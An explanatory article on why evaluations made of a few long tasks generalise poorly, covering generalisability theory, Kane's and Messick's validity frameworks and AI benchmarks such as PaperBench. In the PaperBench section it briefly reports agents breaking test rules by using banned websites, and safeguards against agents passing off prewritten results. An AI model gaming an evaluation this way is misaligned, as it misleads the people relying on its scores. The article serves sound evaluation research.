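# Depth versus breadth in task-based evaluation: why a few long tasks limit how far scores generalise

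## What a score on a few tasks is meant to show

In task-based evaluation, an evaluator sets a person or an AI system pieces of work and scores the results. Schools do this with essays and science experiments, and AI developers do it with programming jobs. Evaluators have limited time and money. With eight hours for each examinee, an evaluator could set two four-hour projects, eight one-hour tasks or eighty six-minute tasks. The projects most closely resemble real work, and a careful reader of them can see how an examinee plans, goes wrong and recovers, but the eighty short tasks cover a much wider range of work.

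Medical examiners have faced this choice. An objective structured clinical examination sends each candidate round a series of timed stations, with a different clinical problem at each. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* describes one for surgical residents that needed 38 stations in three hours to reach a reliability (consistency of scores, from 0 to 1) above 0.8. Allowing only about four and a half minutes a station raised doubts about depth. The alternative was eight half-hour stations over four hours.

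### Terms

A task is one self-contained piece of work that an evaluator gives to an examinee and scores. The domain is all the tasks the evaluator wants the score to apply to, and the construct is the ability or quality the evaluator takes the score to measure. For a test made of ten faulty programs, the domain might be all the repair jobs at a software company, and the construct might be debugging skill. Depth is how much time, detail and realism go into each task. Breadth is how many tasks, and how many kinds of task, the evaluator samples from the domain.

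Much of the evidence on depth and breadth comes from performance assessment, in which examinees carry out realistic work instead of choosing among given answers. Davey, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Psychometric Considerations for the Next Generation of Performance Assessment*, give the driving test as an example that needs no justification, since answering multiple-choice questions about driving is not the same as driving. They also point out that a long task takes as much time as many short questions and so yields far fewer independent samples of behaviour. Examinees also differ in which tasks they do well on, so a reliable score needs many tasks.

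Validity is how well evidence and argument support a stated interpretation or use of a score, so it is a property of the interpretation rather than the test. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* likewise ties validity to a specific interpretation for a given use. Two four-hour projects might be good evidence that a system can build a working online shop but poor evidence that it is a better programmer than its rival. Reliability is how consistent scores or rankings would be if the evaluator repeated the evaluation under other acceptable conditions, such as with different tasks from the same domain, on another day or with another rater.

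A reliable test can still leave out important parts of what its users say it measures, a fault called construct underrepresentation. For instance, a test made up of eighty six-minute tasks may include nothing that requires an hour of sustained planning. Even when a test does not have this fault, separate evidence is needed to infer performance in the real setting of interest from performance on test-like tasks. Testing specialists call this inference extrapolation.

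### How generalisability theory splits a score

Generalisability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from examinees, tasks, occasions, raters and their combinations. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues published the first article on it in 1963 and a full treatment in 1972. It separates the sources of error that classical test theory had combined into a single term. Shavelson and Webb (1981) set out Cronbach's reasoning in *Generalizability Theory*. A decision maker has one score out of many that would have served just as well, and uses it as if it were the examinee's average over all of them, which is called the universe score. The question of reliability then becomes how accurately one can generalise from the sample to the universe.

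In the simplest design every examinee does every task once. Each score is then the sum of four parts: the overall average, the examinee's general level relative to that average, the task's general difficulty, and whatever remains. Suppose that Ana and Ben each do two tasks, with these invented marks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: Ana | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Case A: Ben | 60 | 40 | 50 |
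| Case B: Ana | 85 | 35 | 60 |
| Case B: Ben | 45 | 55 | 50 |

The averages are the same in both cases. The overall mean is 55, Ana averages 5 above it and Ben 5 below, and marks average 10 above it on task 1 and 10 below on task 2. In case A, adding these figures gives every mark exactly. For example, Ana's 70 on task 1 is 55 + 5 + 10. If the evaluator had set only task 2, the harder one, both would have scored lower, but Ana would still have led by 10. In case B, Ana's mark is 15 higher than the same sum on task 1 and 15 lower on task 2, while Ben's is 15 lower on task 1 and 15 higher on task 2. If the evaluator had set only task 2, Ben would have led by 20.

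That remainder is task-specific variation, which is how much better or worse an examinee does on a particular task than the examinee's general level and the task's general difficulty would predict. When each examinee tries each task only once, the remainder also includes luck, and only reruns (further attempts at the same task) can separate the two.

*Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) gives a larger example, using hypothetical times for five soldiers to load a revolver, clear a stoppage and unload it. Some tasks took much longer than others, partly because clearing a stoppage has fewer steps. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) was 20 between tasks and 14.1 between soldiers. But the variance for combinations of soldier and task was zero. Soldiers who were quick at one task were quick at the others, so the choice of task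 didn't affect their ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out that on AI leaderboards, too, a task that is equally hard for all systems leaves their relative scores unchanged, as long as they all face the same tasks.

### The coefficient

Write s_p for the variance of lasting differences between examinees, s_pt for the task-specific variance (with residual error included), and n for the number of tasks. Averaging over n tasks drawn independently from the domain divides the task-specific variance by n. The generalisability coefficient is the share of variation in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between examinees:

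s_p / (s_p + s_pt/n)

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is approximately the correlation to expect between two sets of scores if the evaluator tested the same examinees twice, with a new draw of n tasks each time. Because the formula includes s_p, the coefficient depends on the group of examinees as well as the test. The same tasks give a high value for a group with widely varying ability and a low one for a group with similar ability, even when each score is equally precise.

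The formula omits task difficulty because it concerns rankings. Difficulty does matter for a claim that an examinee would succeed on 60% of the domain, since an easy draw of tasks inflates everyone's score. The error for such a claim therefore also includes the variance between tasks, divided by n. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a writing test with three prompts and two raters, where the coefficient is 0.74 for ranking the writers and 0.68 for judging their absolute level. Difficulty also affects rankings if each examinee receives different tasks.

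The same example yields a third figure, 0.88, which deserves some suspicion because it comes from treating the three prompts as the only ones of interest. A writer's knack for those particular prompts then counts as part of the ability rather than as error. The scores are unchanged, but the domain has shrunk from writing prompts in general to those three.

Evaluators can also narrow a domain in less visible ways. In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2000) imagines an evaluator who makes every task a slight modification of the others. Task-specific variance would probably fall and reliability rise, but the score would apply to a narrower range of work. Brennan counts this as a loss of validity and generally advises against it. The theory doesn't determine how wide a domain should be, so the evaluator has to specify and defend it. Hardy and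 colleagues find that in AI evaluation, reliability also depends on what the score is meant to show, since a test may rank complete systems reliably but the underlying models poorly. A complete system includes the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and turns its outputs into actions.

When an evaluation has only one task, the score combines an examinee's general ability with their particular aptitude for that task, and no analysis can separate the two, however closely the evaluator studies the task. NCME follows Brennan in calling this "the problem of one". With two tasks, an evaluator can estimate the task-specific variance, but the estimate is unreliable. Shavelson and Webb regard the instability of estimated variances in samples of the usual size as the Achilles heel of generalisability theory.

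Careful marking does not make scores on a few tasks generalise further either. If two raters agree about one long project, that is evidence that they read it in the same way. Brennan shows that the usual correlation between raters on a single shared task counts task-specific variation as lasting ability, so it almost always overestimates how well scores generalise. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the task-specific variation (s_pt), which is large in nearly all the performance assessments he surveys.

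### Task length under a fixed budget

The coefficient rises with the number of tasks, but a fixed budget ties that number to their length. Let T be the total testing time for each examinee and L the length of one task, so that n = T/L. Task-specific variance may itself change with length, so write it as s_pt(L). The error in the average score is then

s_pt(L)/n = s_pt(L) × L/T

and the coefficient becomes

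s_p / (s_p + s_pt(L) × L/T)

Doubling the total time while keeping tasks the same length halves the error. If tasks are instead made twice as long within the same total time, there are half as many of them. This lowers the error and raises reliability only if the variance per task falls by more than half, that is, if s_pt(2L) is less than half of s_pt(L).

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose a two-hour task consists of two unrelated one-hour tasks, with the marks averaged. Its task-specific variance is half that of a one-hour task, so the evaluator does no better than by setting the two tasks separately. The halves of a real two-hour task usually have more in common. They share a subject and tools, and the second half builds on decisions made in the first, so an examinee who is suited to one half tends to be suited to the other. If the task-specific results on the two halves correlate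 at 0.5, the variance falls only to three-quarters of that of a one-hour task, and the two-hour task is a worse use of the time than two separate one-hour tasks.

A long task is the better choice only if it gives more information than separate short tasks filling the same hours. It might, if the scoring picks up finer differences in quality, or if reading the instructions and setting up take a large share of every short task. Tests of clinical reasoning show on a small scale how asking several questions about one case can help. *Script Concordance Tests* reports that fewer cases with about three questions each gave better reliability, and that many cases with a single question apiece demanded too much of examinees. The benefit also depends on how much scores vary between cases and how much between the items within them. In *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination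 of medical students*, a Korean study, the cases themselves accounted for about 2% of the variation or less and the items within them for most of it, so adding items to each case would have raised reliability. These cases have many separately scored parts, however, unlike a four-hour project that ends in a single pass or fail.

An invented example illustrates the eight-hour choice with numbers. It assumes that s_p is 1 and that task-specific variance is 4 for both one-hour and four-hour tasks, but 10 for six-minute tasks because they are cruder. The last column gives the chance that two evaluations with fresh tasks would put two randomly chosen examinees in the same order if scores follow a normal distribution, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

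| Total time | Tasks | s_pt | Error (s_pt/n) | Coefficient | Same order twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 of four hours | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 8 hours | 8 of one hour | 4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 73% |
| 16 hours | 16 of one hour | 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 80 of six minutes | 10 | 0.125 | 0.89 | 85% |

The two projects have a low coefficient although each is no noisier than a one-hour task. To match the eight one-hour tasks, the four-hour projects would need a variance of 1, a quarter of the assumed figure. The six-minute tasks could be much cruder, since their variance could rise from 10 to 40 before their coefficient dropped to 0.67. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 with the projects as they are would take sixteen of them, or 64 hours per examinee.

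The numbers are made up, but the surgical examinations allow a rough comparison. If both versions had a reliability of exactly 0.8, the error variance in each was a quarter of s_p. The task-specific variance was then 9.5 times s_p for the short stations and twice s_p for the half-hour ones. The half-hour stations therefore had a little over a fifth of the task-specific variance, but they were more than six times as long, so the examination that used them needed an extra hour in total to reach the same reliability. The two examinations had different candidates, so this comparison is only suggestive.

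The effect of total time alone is easier to estimate. In *A Simple Model to Determine the Efficient Duration of Exams*, Ellis (2020) takes a three-hour multiple-choice university exam with a reliability of 0.80 and calculates how reliability would change with the exam's length if the type and difficulty of the questions stayed the same. Reliability would be 0.57 at one hour, 0.73 at two and 0.87 at five, so each extra hour would add less than the one before. The budget formula gives the same values when L is fixed and T varies.

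A higher coefficient isn't always worth the extra testing it requires, either. The Dutch Committee on Tests and Testing asks for at least 0.80 when a test decides something important about an individual. Ellis instead adds up the hours that students spend in the exam and the hours that wrongly failed students spend studying again. If restudying takes a third of the original study time, the total is lowest with an exam of about an hour and a half and a reliability of 0.675. A similar calculation is possible when tasks and raters differ in cost. *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources* (1989) looks for the whole numbers of tasks and raters that give the highest coefficient within a budget.

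The budget formula holds s_p constant, as if tasks of every length measured the same lasting differences between examinees. Four-hour projects might spread examinees further apart than six-minute tasks do, in which case the choice between them should be based on the ratio of s_pt to s_p at each length. The projects might also draw on different abilities. The 0.89 in the table is the reliability of a ranking on six-minute tasks, so an evaluator who cares about four-hour projects still has to extrapolate from the short tasks to the projects.

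Writers on testing have taken four views of the conflict between depth and breadth. The most familiar is that depth improves validity but reduces reliability. Samuel Messick, a psychologist who wrote about performance assessment in the 1990s, doubted this and saw a conflict between describing a performance in detail and interpreting it as evidence of something more general. Those who favour examining a few long tasks closely argue that the abilities of most interest appear only in extended work. Those who favour many tasks answer that one performance is a poor guide to the next, however well the evaluator understands it.

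## The view that depth buys validity at the cost of reliability

The usual argument for long tasks starts with work samples, in which a job applicant does part of the job. Tannenbaum and Katz (2021), in *Validity Considerations in Complex Task Design*, suggest that performance assessment may owe much of its accepted value to employment testing of this kind. The closer a task is to the job, the less an employer has to assume about whether skill in the test carries over. Few such tasks fit into a testing session, though. An employer who sets many short questions instead gets a more reliable score but has to assume more about how it relates to the job.

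Medical examiners describe the same trade-off. In the traditional "long case", a candidate takes a real patient's history, examines the patient and answers questions. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* reports that people regard the long case as highly valid because it can explore a true-to-life situation in depth, but that candidates meet different patients, and even the same patient may respond differently to different candidates. *Professionalism and Empathy Assessment in Undergraduate Medical Students*, a systematic review, reports a trade-off between standardisation and authenticity. Questionnaires are efficient and easy to compare, but they record students' opinions of themselves. Workplace ratings are based on what students do, but some raters are lenient and some let one good impression influence all their other ratings.

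### Kane's chain of inferences

The view is most convincing when it specifies which inference each kind of task supports. Michael Kane, a testing theorist, treats the interpretation of a score as an argument in steps. Scoring turns a performance into a mark. Generalisation goes from the marks on these tasks to the examinee's likely average on all tasks of that kind. Extrapolation goes from that average to performance in the setting the evaluator cares about. Crooks, Kane and Cohen (1996), in *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments*, place these steps in a longer chain that begins with how examiners administer the tasks and ends with the effects on students.

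They also distinguish two domains. The assessed domain is the collection of tasks and conditions from which the test is in effect a random sample, such as all the one-hour repair jobs an evaluator might have set. The target domain is everything the interpretation covers, which might be all the repair work at a company, including jobs that take a week. Generalisation stays within the assessed domain, and extrapolation goes from there to the target domain.

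Any step can fail while the others hold. *Validity Evidence for Assessments* (Lane, 1999) describes a scoring failure in Kansas's state tests, where teachers' marks depended partly on answer length, which was not a marking criterion. Generalisation fails when there are too few tasks. Extrapolation fails when the test's conditions exclude something that matters outside it, such as the freedom to work slowly. Lane and colleagues found two mathematics questions on which students with more time tended to do better, because many used trial and error, an acceptable method that may be slower than others.

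With eight hours per examinee, the evaluator cannot strengthen every step of the argument at once. Replacing eight one-hour tasks with two four-hour projects strengthens extrapolation, because the assessed domain is closer to the target, but weakens generalisation, which then depends on two tasks instead of eight. Using eighty six-minute tasks strengthens generalisation and weakens extrapolation. Kane, Crooks and Cohen made this point about performance assessment in 1999, as Lane reports, and argued that evaluators should give most attention to the weakest part of the argument. For instance, if six-minute tasks leave out most of what the job requires, adding eighty more improves generalisation, which was already strong, but not extrapolation.

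### Putting the trade-off in numbers

The chain doesn't show how much generalisation is worth giving up for better extrapolation. For a claim about how examinees rank, a standard formula does:

correlation with target = true correlation × √reliability

The true correlation here is between examinees' average scores on all possible tasks in the assessed domain and their average scores on all possible tasks in the target domain.

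The square root comes from the way error enters a score. An observed score is the examinee's average over the assessed domain plus an error that depends on which tasks the evaluator drew. That error is uncorrelated with target performance, so it spreads the scores out without changing their covariance with target performance. Reliability is the share of score variance that comes from the domain averages, so the standard deviation of those averages is √reliability times that of the scores, and the correlation with target performance shrinks by the same factor.

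The eight-hour example already has reliabilities for tasks of three lengths. The table adds invented values for the true correlations, with three alternatives for the six-minute tasks.

| Eight hours of testing | Reliability | True correlation | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks of four hours | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 8 tasks of one hour | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 80 tasks of six minutes | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
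| 80 tasks of six minutes | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 80 tasks of six minutes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

If the true correlation for short tasks is 0.70, the one-hour tasks are the better test despite being less reliable. The short tasks become the better test once their true correlation passes about 0.82. To beat the two four-hour projects, they need a true correlation of only about 0.58, because the projects are so unreliable. Even if the projects had a true correlation of 1, their scores would correlate with the target at only 0.58, compared with 0.66 for short tasks with a true correlation of 0.70.

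The comparison also depends on the total time. With two hours instead of eight, two one-hour tasks would reach 0.55 and twenty six-minute tasks 0.57, again taking 0.70 as the true correlation for short tasks. With forty hours, the one-hour tasks would reach 0.91 and the six-minute tasks 0.69. The four-hour projects would overtake the short tasks at twenty hours, with five projects (0.71 against 0.68). More testing reduces the error from the draw of tasks but does not change the true correlation, so no number of these short tasks could raise the result above 0.70. I think this is the best argument for depth from the formula, and it is much stronger for an evaluator with a week per examinee than for one with an afternoon.

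### Bandwidth and fidelity

Lee Cronbach called a related conflict the bandwidth–fidelity dilemma, borrowing the terms from communication engineering. Bandwidth is the range of things a test provides information about, and fidelity is how dependable each piece of information is. An interviewer with an hour can ask about ten qualities and learn little for certain about any of them, or spend the hour on one and be more certain about it.

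"Fidelity" causes confusion here because Lane, and Tannenbaum and Katz, use it for how closely a task resembles real work. A four-hour software project has high fidelity in their sense but usually low fidelity in Cronbach's, because it involves planning, coding, testing and explaining but gives only one noisy measurement of each. Bandwidth, which is how many qualities a test covers, also isn't quite the same as breadth. Eighty short repair tasks may have a narrow bandwidth, despite their number, if they all draw on the same skill.

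Personnel psychologists have argued over the dilemma in choosing personality tests. *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection* asks whether employers should assess applicants on narrow traits or on broad ones such as the "Big Five". It observes that most practitioners and researchers seem to assume that narrow measures are better. The formula suggests that the better choice depends on what the employer wants to predict. A dependable measure of orderliness might have a high true correlation with how well someone keeps records but a low one with overall job performance.

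### The attenuation paradox

Unreliability weakens correlations, an effect psychologists call "attenuation". If the true correlation stayed fixed, a more reliable test would always correlate better with its target. *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?* notes that we would naturally expect reliability to equal the square of validity, which is the formula above with a true correlation of 1. But it adds that this holds only up to a point, beyond which higher reliability can mean lower validity. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954.

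In *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, Engelhard (1993) traces the paradox to Harold Gulliksen's 1945 advice that reliable tests should use questions that correlate highly with one another and that about half of the examinees can answer. A year later, Ledyard Tucker considered the extreme case, in which every question is perfectly reliable and equally hard. Anyone who passed one question would pass them all, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks. Such a test would sort examinees into two groups with complete consistency but couldn't distinguish between people in the same group.

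A hypothetical test of eighty pass/fail questions illustrates the effect numerically. Ability is normally distributed, and on each question the half of examinees who perform above average pass. Performance on different questions is related only through ability.

| Correlation between ability and performance on each question | Reliability | True correlation | Correlation of total score with ability |
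|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The formula still holds in every row. As it becomes more common for the same people to pass and fail each question, reliability rises slightly, but the true correlation falls by more, because the total score increasingly shows only whether someone is above or below average.

Frederic Lord (1954) thought the discussion had exaggerated the problem. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, he argued that the ordinary correlation coefficient was the wrong measure because scores and ability have a curved relationship in these cases. With a coefficient that allows for curvature, the paradox remained, but over a smaller range. Lord also warned against greatly overestimating how far it occurs in actual achievement and aptitude tests. Mixing easy and hard questions avoids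 Tucker's extreme case.

A more practical worry is that tasks will be made alike in content, which Brennan advises against. In 1982 Kane used a sampling model of validity to show how standardising a test creates systematic errors, so increasing reliability may reduce validity. Crooks and colleagues list several ways to raise generalisability that carry this risk, including narrowing the range of content, using fewer formats and making marking criteria more uniform. They discuss three science investigations, on paper towels, the habitats of sow bugs and electrical components hidden in boxes, where students' results correlated weakly. The correlations might have been much higher if all three had been about electricity, but the score would then have applied only to electricity and not to science as a whole.

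Suppose the evaluator with eight one-hour programming tasks replaces them with eight variations on one kind of repair, and the task-specific variance falls from 4 to 1. Reliability rises from 0.67 to 0.89. If the true correlation with programming work in general was 0.95 before, the change is worth making only if that correlation stays above about 0.82. This is the same break-even value as for the six-minute tasks, but these tasks still take an hour each. An evaluator can therefore gain reliability and lose validity without reducing depth in the sense of time per task.

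### Are validity and reliability rivals?

The eight-hour example doesn't fit the common view that evaluators trade validity and reliability for each other. The four-hour projects have a true correlation of 0.95 with the target, but the scores the evaluator obtains correlate with it at only 0.55. For anyone using those scores to predict who will do the real work best, this is a loss of validity, nearly all of it caused by unreliability.

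Crooks and colleagues accept the traditional principle that generalisability sets an upper limit on validity. In the formula, that limit is √reliability, the value reached when the true correlation is 1. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* reports that most generalisability coefficients for OSCEs lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Scores from an examination in that range could correlate with clinical performance at no more than about 0.71 to 0.77, even if its stations tested exactly the abilities that practice requires.

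Having few tasks can weaken extrapolation too. Tannenbaum and Katz warn that a small number of performance tasks may leave out important parts of the work, a problem called construct underrepresentation. Two software projects might each be very lifelike and still not represent the job, because neither includes security work, old code or a difficult customer.

More accurately, depth often helps extrapolation but harms generalisation, and a valid claim about general ability needs both. Messick doubted the common view for other reasons, but a fixed budget does force a choice between depth and breadth.

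How much the conflict matters depends on how the assessment is used. A teacher who comments on one essay so that the student can improve it makes no claim about other essays. Crooks and colleagues agree that generalisation and extrapolation matter less in that case, although the teacher still has to apply consistent standards. They accept that the importance of generalisability varies with the purpose, but reject Pamela Moss's argument that validity is sometimes possible without it. The conflict is also milder when the claim is about a group. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress gives different tasks to different students, as Tannenbaum and Katz note, so it can measure the group reliably even though no student does enough tasks for a reliable individual score.

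### The unknown true correlation

In the eight-hour example, the choice of task length for an individual ranking depended on two true correlations, 0.95 and 0.70, both of which were invented. Evaluators often assume something like the higher figure for long tasks because long tasks look like real work. Leighton (2019) cautions in *The risk–return trade‐off* that although true-to-life tasks can elicit high-level abilities, they also introduce complications that can distort what a score appears to show. For example, an examinee might fail a realistic accounting simulation because of an unfamiliar screen layout rather than poor judgement about the accounts.

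Leighton proposes checking how examinees arrive at their answers. Evaluators identify the knowledge and skills they want to measure, choose or build tasks to elicit them, and then collect evidence that examinees use them, for instance by having examinees think aloud as they work. Leighton illustrates the process with simulations for accountants, and says that many testing programmes skip this work or do it badly because of the labour and cost. Without such evidence, evaluators are assuming that scores on a long task extrapolate merely because the task looks realistic.

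The true correlation for short tasks is no easier to assume. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for evaluating AI, uses International Mathematical Olympiad problems as an example of a reasoning test. It raises two questions about accuracy on these problems, whether it predicts results on other tests, such as common-sense reasoning benchmarks, and whether it carries over to other settings. A very large set of Olympiad problems could rank AI systems reliably and still leave both questions open.

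An evaluator can estimate the true correlation by giving short and long tasks to the same examinees, using the long tasks as a proxy for the target. The observed correlation will be too low because both sets of scores contain error, so the evaluator divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the 80 six-minute tasks and two four-hour projects correlate at 0.38, with reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.33, the estimated true correlation is 0.70.

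That estimate depends on the reliability figure for the projects, which is hard to establish from two tasks per examinee. Given the same observed correlation, a reliability of 0.20 would imply a true correlation of 0.90, and a reliability of 0.50 would imply one of 0.57. This range includes both break-even points, 0.58 and 0.82, so the data couldn't show which length of task to prefer. The correction can also be biased upwards. Johnson (1950), in *Test Reliability and Correction for Attenuation*, cited evidence that when two supposedly equivalent forms of a test differ in content, the measured reliability tends to fall but the correlation with other traits does not. Correcting with the lower reliability then gives a correlation that is too high. An evaluator who hopes to replace long tasks with short ones therefore first needs results from a good number of long tasks.

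## Messick's view: detailed description against general interpretation

The two four-hour projects in the eight-hour example closely resembled real work, but scores on them were poor predictors of performance in that work. Calling such a test "valid but unreliable" doesn't specify what the score is valid for. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) instead describes the conflict as one between describing a specific task in detail and interpreting the score more generally.

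Performance tasks take a long time, so an evaluator who examines each one closely can't cover enough of the domain to generalise. People often see this as a trade-off between validity and reliability. Messick thought it might be better described as a trade-off between an accurate account of what happened on a complex task and "the power of construct interpretation". Messick added that it is a design problem that needs careful handling either way.

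Power here seems to mean how much an interpretation covers beyond the tasks themselves. "This examinee fixed the memory leak but broke the login page" describes what happened on specific tasks. "This examinee is good at debugging" interprets the performance as a sign of a construct, so it also applies to thousands of programs the examinee has never seen.

A year earlier, Messick (1994), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, had listed breadth versus depth of coverage as one of several contrasts within a larger contrast between task-driven and construct-driven assessment. A film prize is task-driven because the jury is judging the film itself, so one film is enough even if the director's next one is bad. A film school that asks applicants for a short film is construct-driven because it wants evidence of talent, and one film may not provide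 enough.

### Generalisability as part of validity

Messick's description follows from a wider theory in which validity belongs to the meaning of scores. Testing specialists had traditionally divided validity into separate types that could substitute for one another. Messick treated it as a single judgement with six aspects:

- Content: the tasks are relevant to the domain and representative of it.
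- Substantive: examinees actually use the mental processes that the tasks are supposed to require.
- Structural: the way marks combine into a score fits the structure of the ability.
- Generalisability: the interpretation holds across tasks, settings and groups of people.
- External: scores relate to other measures and to behaviour outside the test as the theory predicts.
- Consequential: the effects of using the scores are acceptable, and any harm doesn't come from flaws in the test.

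Messick treats generalisability as one of six aspects of validity, not as a competing goal. He says that evidence about generalisability sets the boundaries of what a score means. If results on three programming projects correlate weakly with results on others, the marks can validly describe performance on those three but still be weak evidence about programming in general.

Messick did not require every form of evidence for every test. Evaluators who cannot collect one form, perhaps because they have too few examinees, can rely more on the others, but they need to justify the omission.

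### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

Messick names two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, which can affect both short and long tasks. Six-minute tasks may leave out sustained planning, and two long projects may leave out security work. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, which means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. The cause may be irrelevant difficulty, as when hard reading passages lower the science marks of poor readers, or irrelevant easiness, as when a musician in a sight-reading test has already practised the piece.

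Confusing wording or clues in the answer options can cause this problem in short questions, and the kind of complications Leighton warns about can cause it in long tasks. Messick thought the problem especially relevant to realistic simulations, because people handle complicated situations by responding to contextual clues, which may have nothing to do with the construct.

Adding tasks removes only some of the irrelevant variance. An examinee who already knows the software used in one project has an advantage only on that project, which affects the overall score much less in a test of forty projects than in a test of two. But if every project rewards fluent English, fluent examinees keep their advantage however many projects there are. Their fluency is then counted in the generalisability coefficient as part of the lasting difference between examinees, so a high coefficient is not evidence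 that the test is free of irrelevant variance.

What counts as irrelevant also depends on how the construct is defined. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This skill could be considered irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. Defining the construct broadly therefore makes it harder to criticise a long task for measuring something irrelevant, but easier to criticise it for leaving something out.

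Advocates of performance assessment often called it "authentic" and "direct". In the 1994 article, Messick treated these words as promises about the two threats. He took "authentic" to mean that the assessment leaves out nothing important, and "direct" to mean that nothing irrelevant gets in.

### Two senses of "representative"

Messick points out that "representative" has two meanings in assessment. A sample of tasks is representative if it covers the important parts of the domain. A single task can also represent real performance by reproducing the processes involved, as a flight simulator does for flying. A good assessment is representative in both senses, but eighty short repairs are more likely to cover the domain, and a four-hour project is more likely to reproduce the processes of real work.

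To sample a domain well, the evaluator also has to decide which parts are important. Messick mentions two standards, what people actually do and what distinguishes experts, and notes that the two would usually emphasise different tasks. Programmers might spend most of the week on routine changes, while the best stand out by tracing rare failures, so a sample weighted by hours worked would contain few such failures.

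The claim that a task reproduces a process also needs evidence, since examinees may not do the task the way its designer expects. For example, someone could finish a planning exercise by copying an old plan. Messick suggests having examinees think aloud, as Leighton also proposes, as well as timing the segments of a task and checking how scores on its parts correlate.

### One agent and three claims

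PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI test in which AI agents try to reproduce the experiments in machine-learning papers without using the original code. It has 20 papers, each of which would take a human expert at least several days to reproduce. Suppose an agent attempts three of them and does well. An evaluator might then make any of three claims.

**"This agent reproduced these three papers"** is a claim about specifics, and depth supports it. The designers wrote a marking scheme for each paper with one of its authors, with 8,316 pass/fail requirements across all the papers. They run each submission on a fresh machine so that an agent can't pass off results it has written into a file. They also guard against irrelevant easiness by banning certain websites, including the authors' code repositories. In their own experiments, they found 10 violations in 646 runs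 and set those scores to zero.

Even so, a high score is not quite enough to say that an agent "reproduced" a paper. The score is a weighted average that includes credit for code that looks correct, whether or not it produces the published results. Messick criticised a similar feature in an algebra placement test that Kane had analysed, where strength in some skills could make up for weakness in others. An evaluator who says "reproduced" should therefore check the requirements about results separately. A cheaper version of PaperBench marks only the code, and for o1, an OpenAI model of the time, scores on the two versions correlated at 0.48. This suggests that success at writing the code is a poor guide to success at getting the experiments to work, though a figure from a single model doesn't show how well the cheaper version would rank different agents.

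The claim that an agent "can reproduce machine-learning papers" is about a domain, and three papers are a small sample of it. If the papers were a random draw and each attempt either passed or failed, an agent that could reproduce half of all papers would pass all three one time in eight. An agent with a success rate of 37% would do so about one time in twenty. To pass twenty out of twenty that often, an agent would need a success rate of about 86%.

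However, the PaperBench papers are not a random sample of machine learning research. The designers started with papers that one conference had selected for special presentation in 2024, then chose those suitable for the test. They also gave agents clarifications from the original authors. These remove irrelevant difficulty if the construct is carrying out clearly specified experiments, but they cause underrepresentation if it is reproducing papers as published, because coping with missing details is then part of the skill.

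Starace and colleagues reported that models did not yet outperform their human baseline, a general statement based on three papers. Machine-learning PhDs attempted those papers, and after 48 hours their best attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. Agents have improved greatly since then, but even at the time the result described those three papers better than the other seventeen.

The claim that an agent can do research includes the claim that it can choose a question, design experiments and decide whether a surprising result is real. In PaperBench, most of this is already settled in the paper the agent has to reproduce. More reproductions would strengthen the claim that the agent can reproduce papers, but even reproducing every paper in the field would not show that it can do the rest of research. To support the broader claim, the evaluator would need other measures of research ability,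 evidence that PaperBench scores agree with them, and evidence that the scores reflect more than programming skill or memory of the literature.

### Matching evidence to claims about AI

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI benchmarks in general. They ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, or about a construct. They then ask whether the evaluator measured what the claim is about. If not, the inference may go straight from the measurement to the claim or pass through a construct. They require more evidence when the gap between measurement and claim is greater.

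Their main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A claim about accuracy on such questions mainly needs evidence that the set covers the subject and that results hold in other contexts. For a claim about answering scientific questions in general, they also want evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on some other standard, such as real graduate exams. They found no such evidence in the original GPQA paper. A claim about general reasoning needs all of this evidence and more. They note that nobody had yet compared GPQA accuracy with other explicit tests of reasoning or shown that it measures more than knowledge and memorisation.

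Salaudeen and colleagues allow a score to be valid for prediction even if nobody can say exactly what it measures, whereas Messick brings all evidence under the meaning of the construct. This disagreement affects the choice between depth and breadth. If PaperBench scores reliably predicted how much time an agent saves a laboratory, the laboratory could use them without a theory of research ability. Messick's contrast between describing tasks and interpreting constructs does not easily accommodate this use, although he discusses prediction elsewhere and expects it to make theoretical sense.

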